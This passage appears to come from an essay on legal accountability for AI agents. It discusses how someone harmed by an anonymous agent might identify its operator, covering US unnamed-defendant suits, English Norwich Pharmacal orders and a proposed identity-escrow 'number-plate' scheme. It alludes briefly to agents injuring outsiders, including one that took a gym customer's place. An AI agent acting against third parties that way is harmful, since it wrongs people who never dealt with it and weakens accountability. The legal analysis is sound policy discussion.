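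None of these documents gives an injured outsider a right to learn who operates an unknown agent, though ordinary court procedure can sometimes help. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make a website disclose who holds an account. English courts can make similar orders under a 1973 decision, *Norwich Pharmacal*. Shambaugh might have tried this against GitHub, but he would have needed a plausible legal claim and money for a lawyer, and GitHub's records might have led only to a disposable email address.

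A law could narrow the gap by adopting the number-plate arrangement in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, in which an intermediary holds the operator's identity until somebody has a legal claim. Someone would still have to tell the gym customer that an agent had taken her place. The EU has not adopted the arrangement, and neither the joint guidance nor Singapore's framework recommends it.
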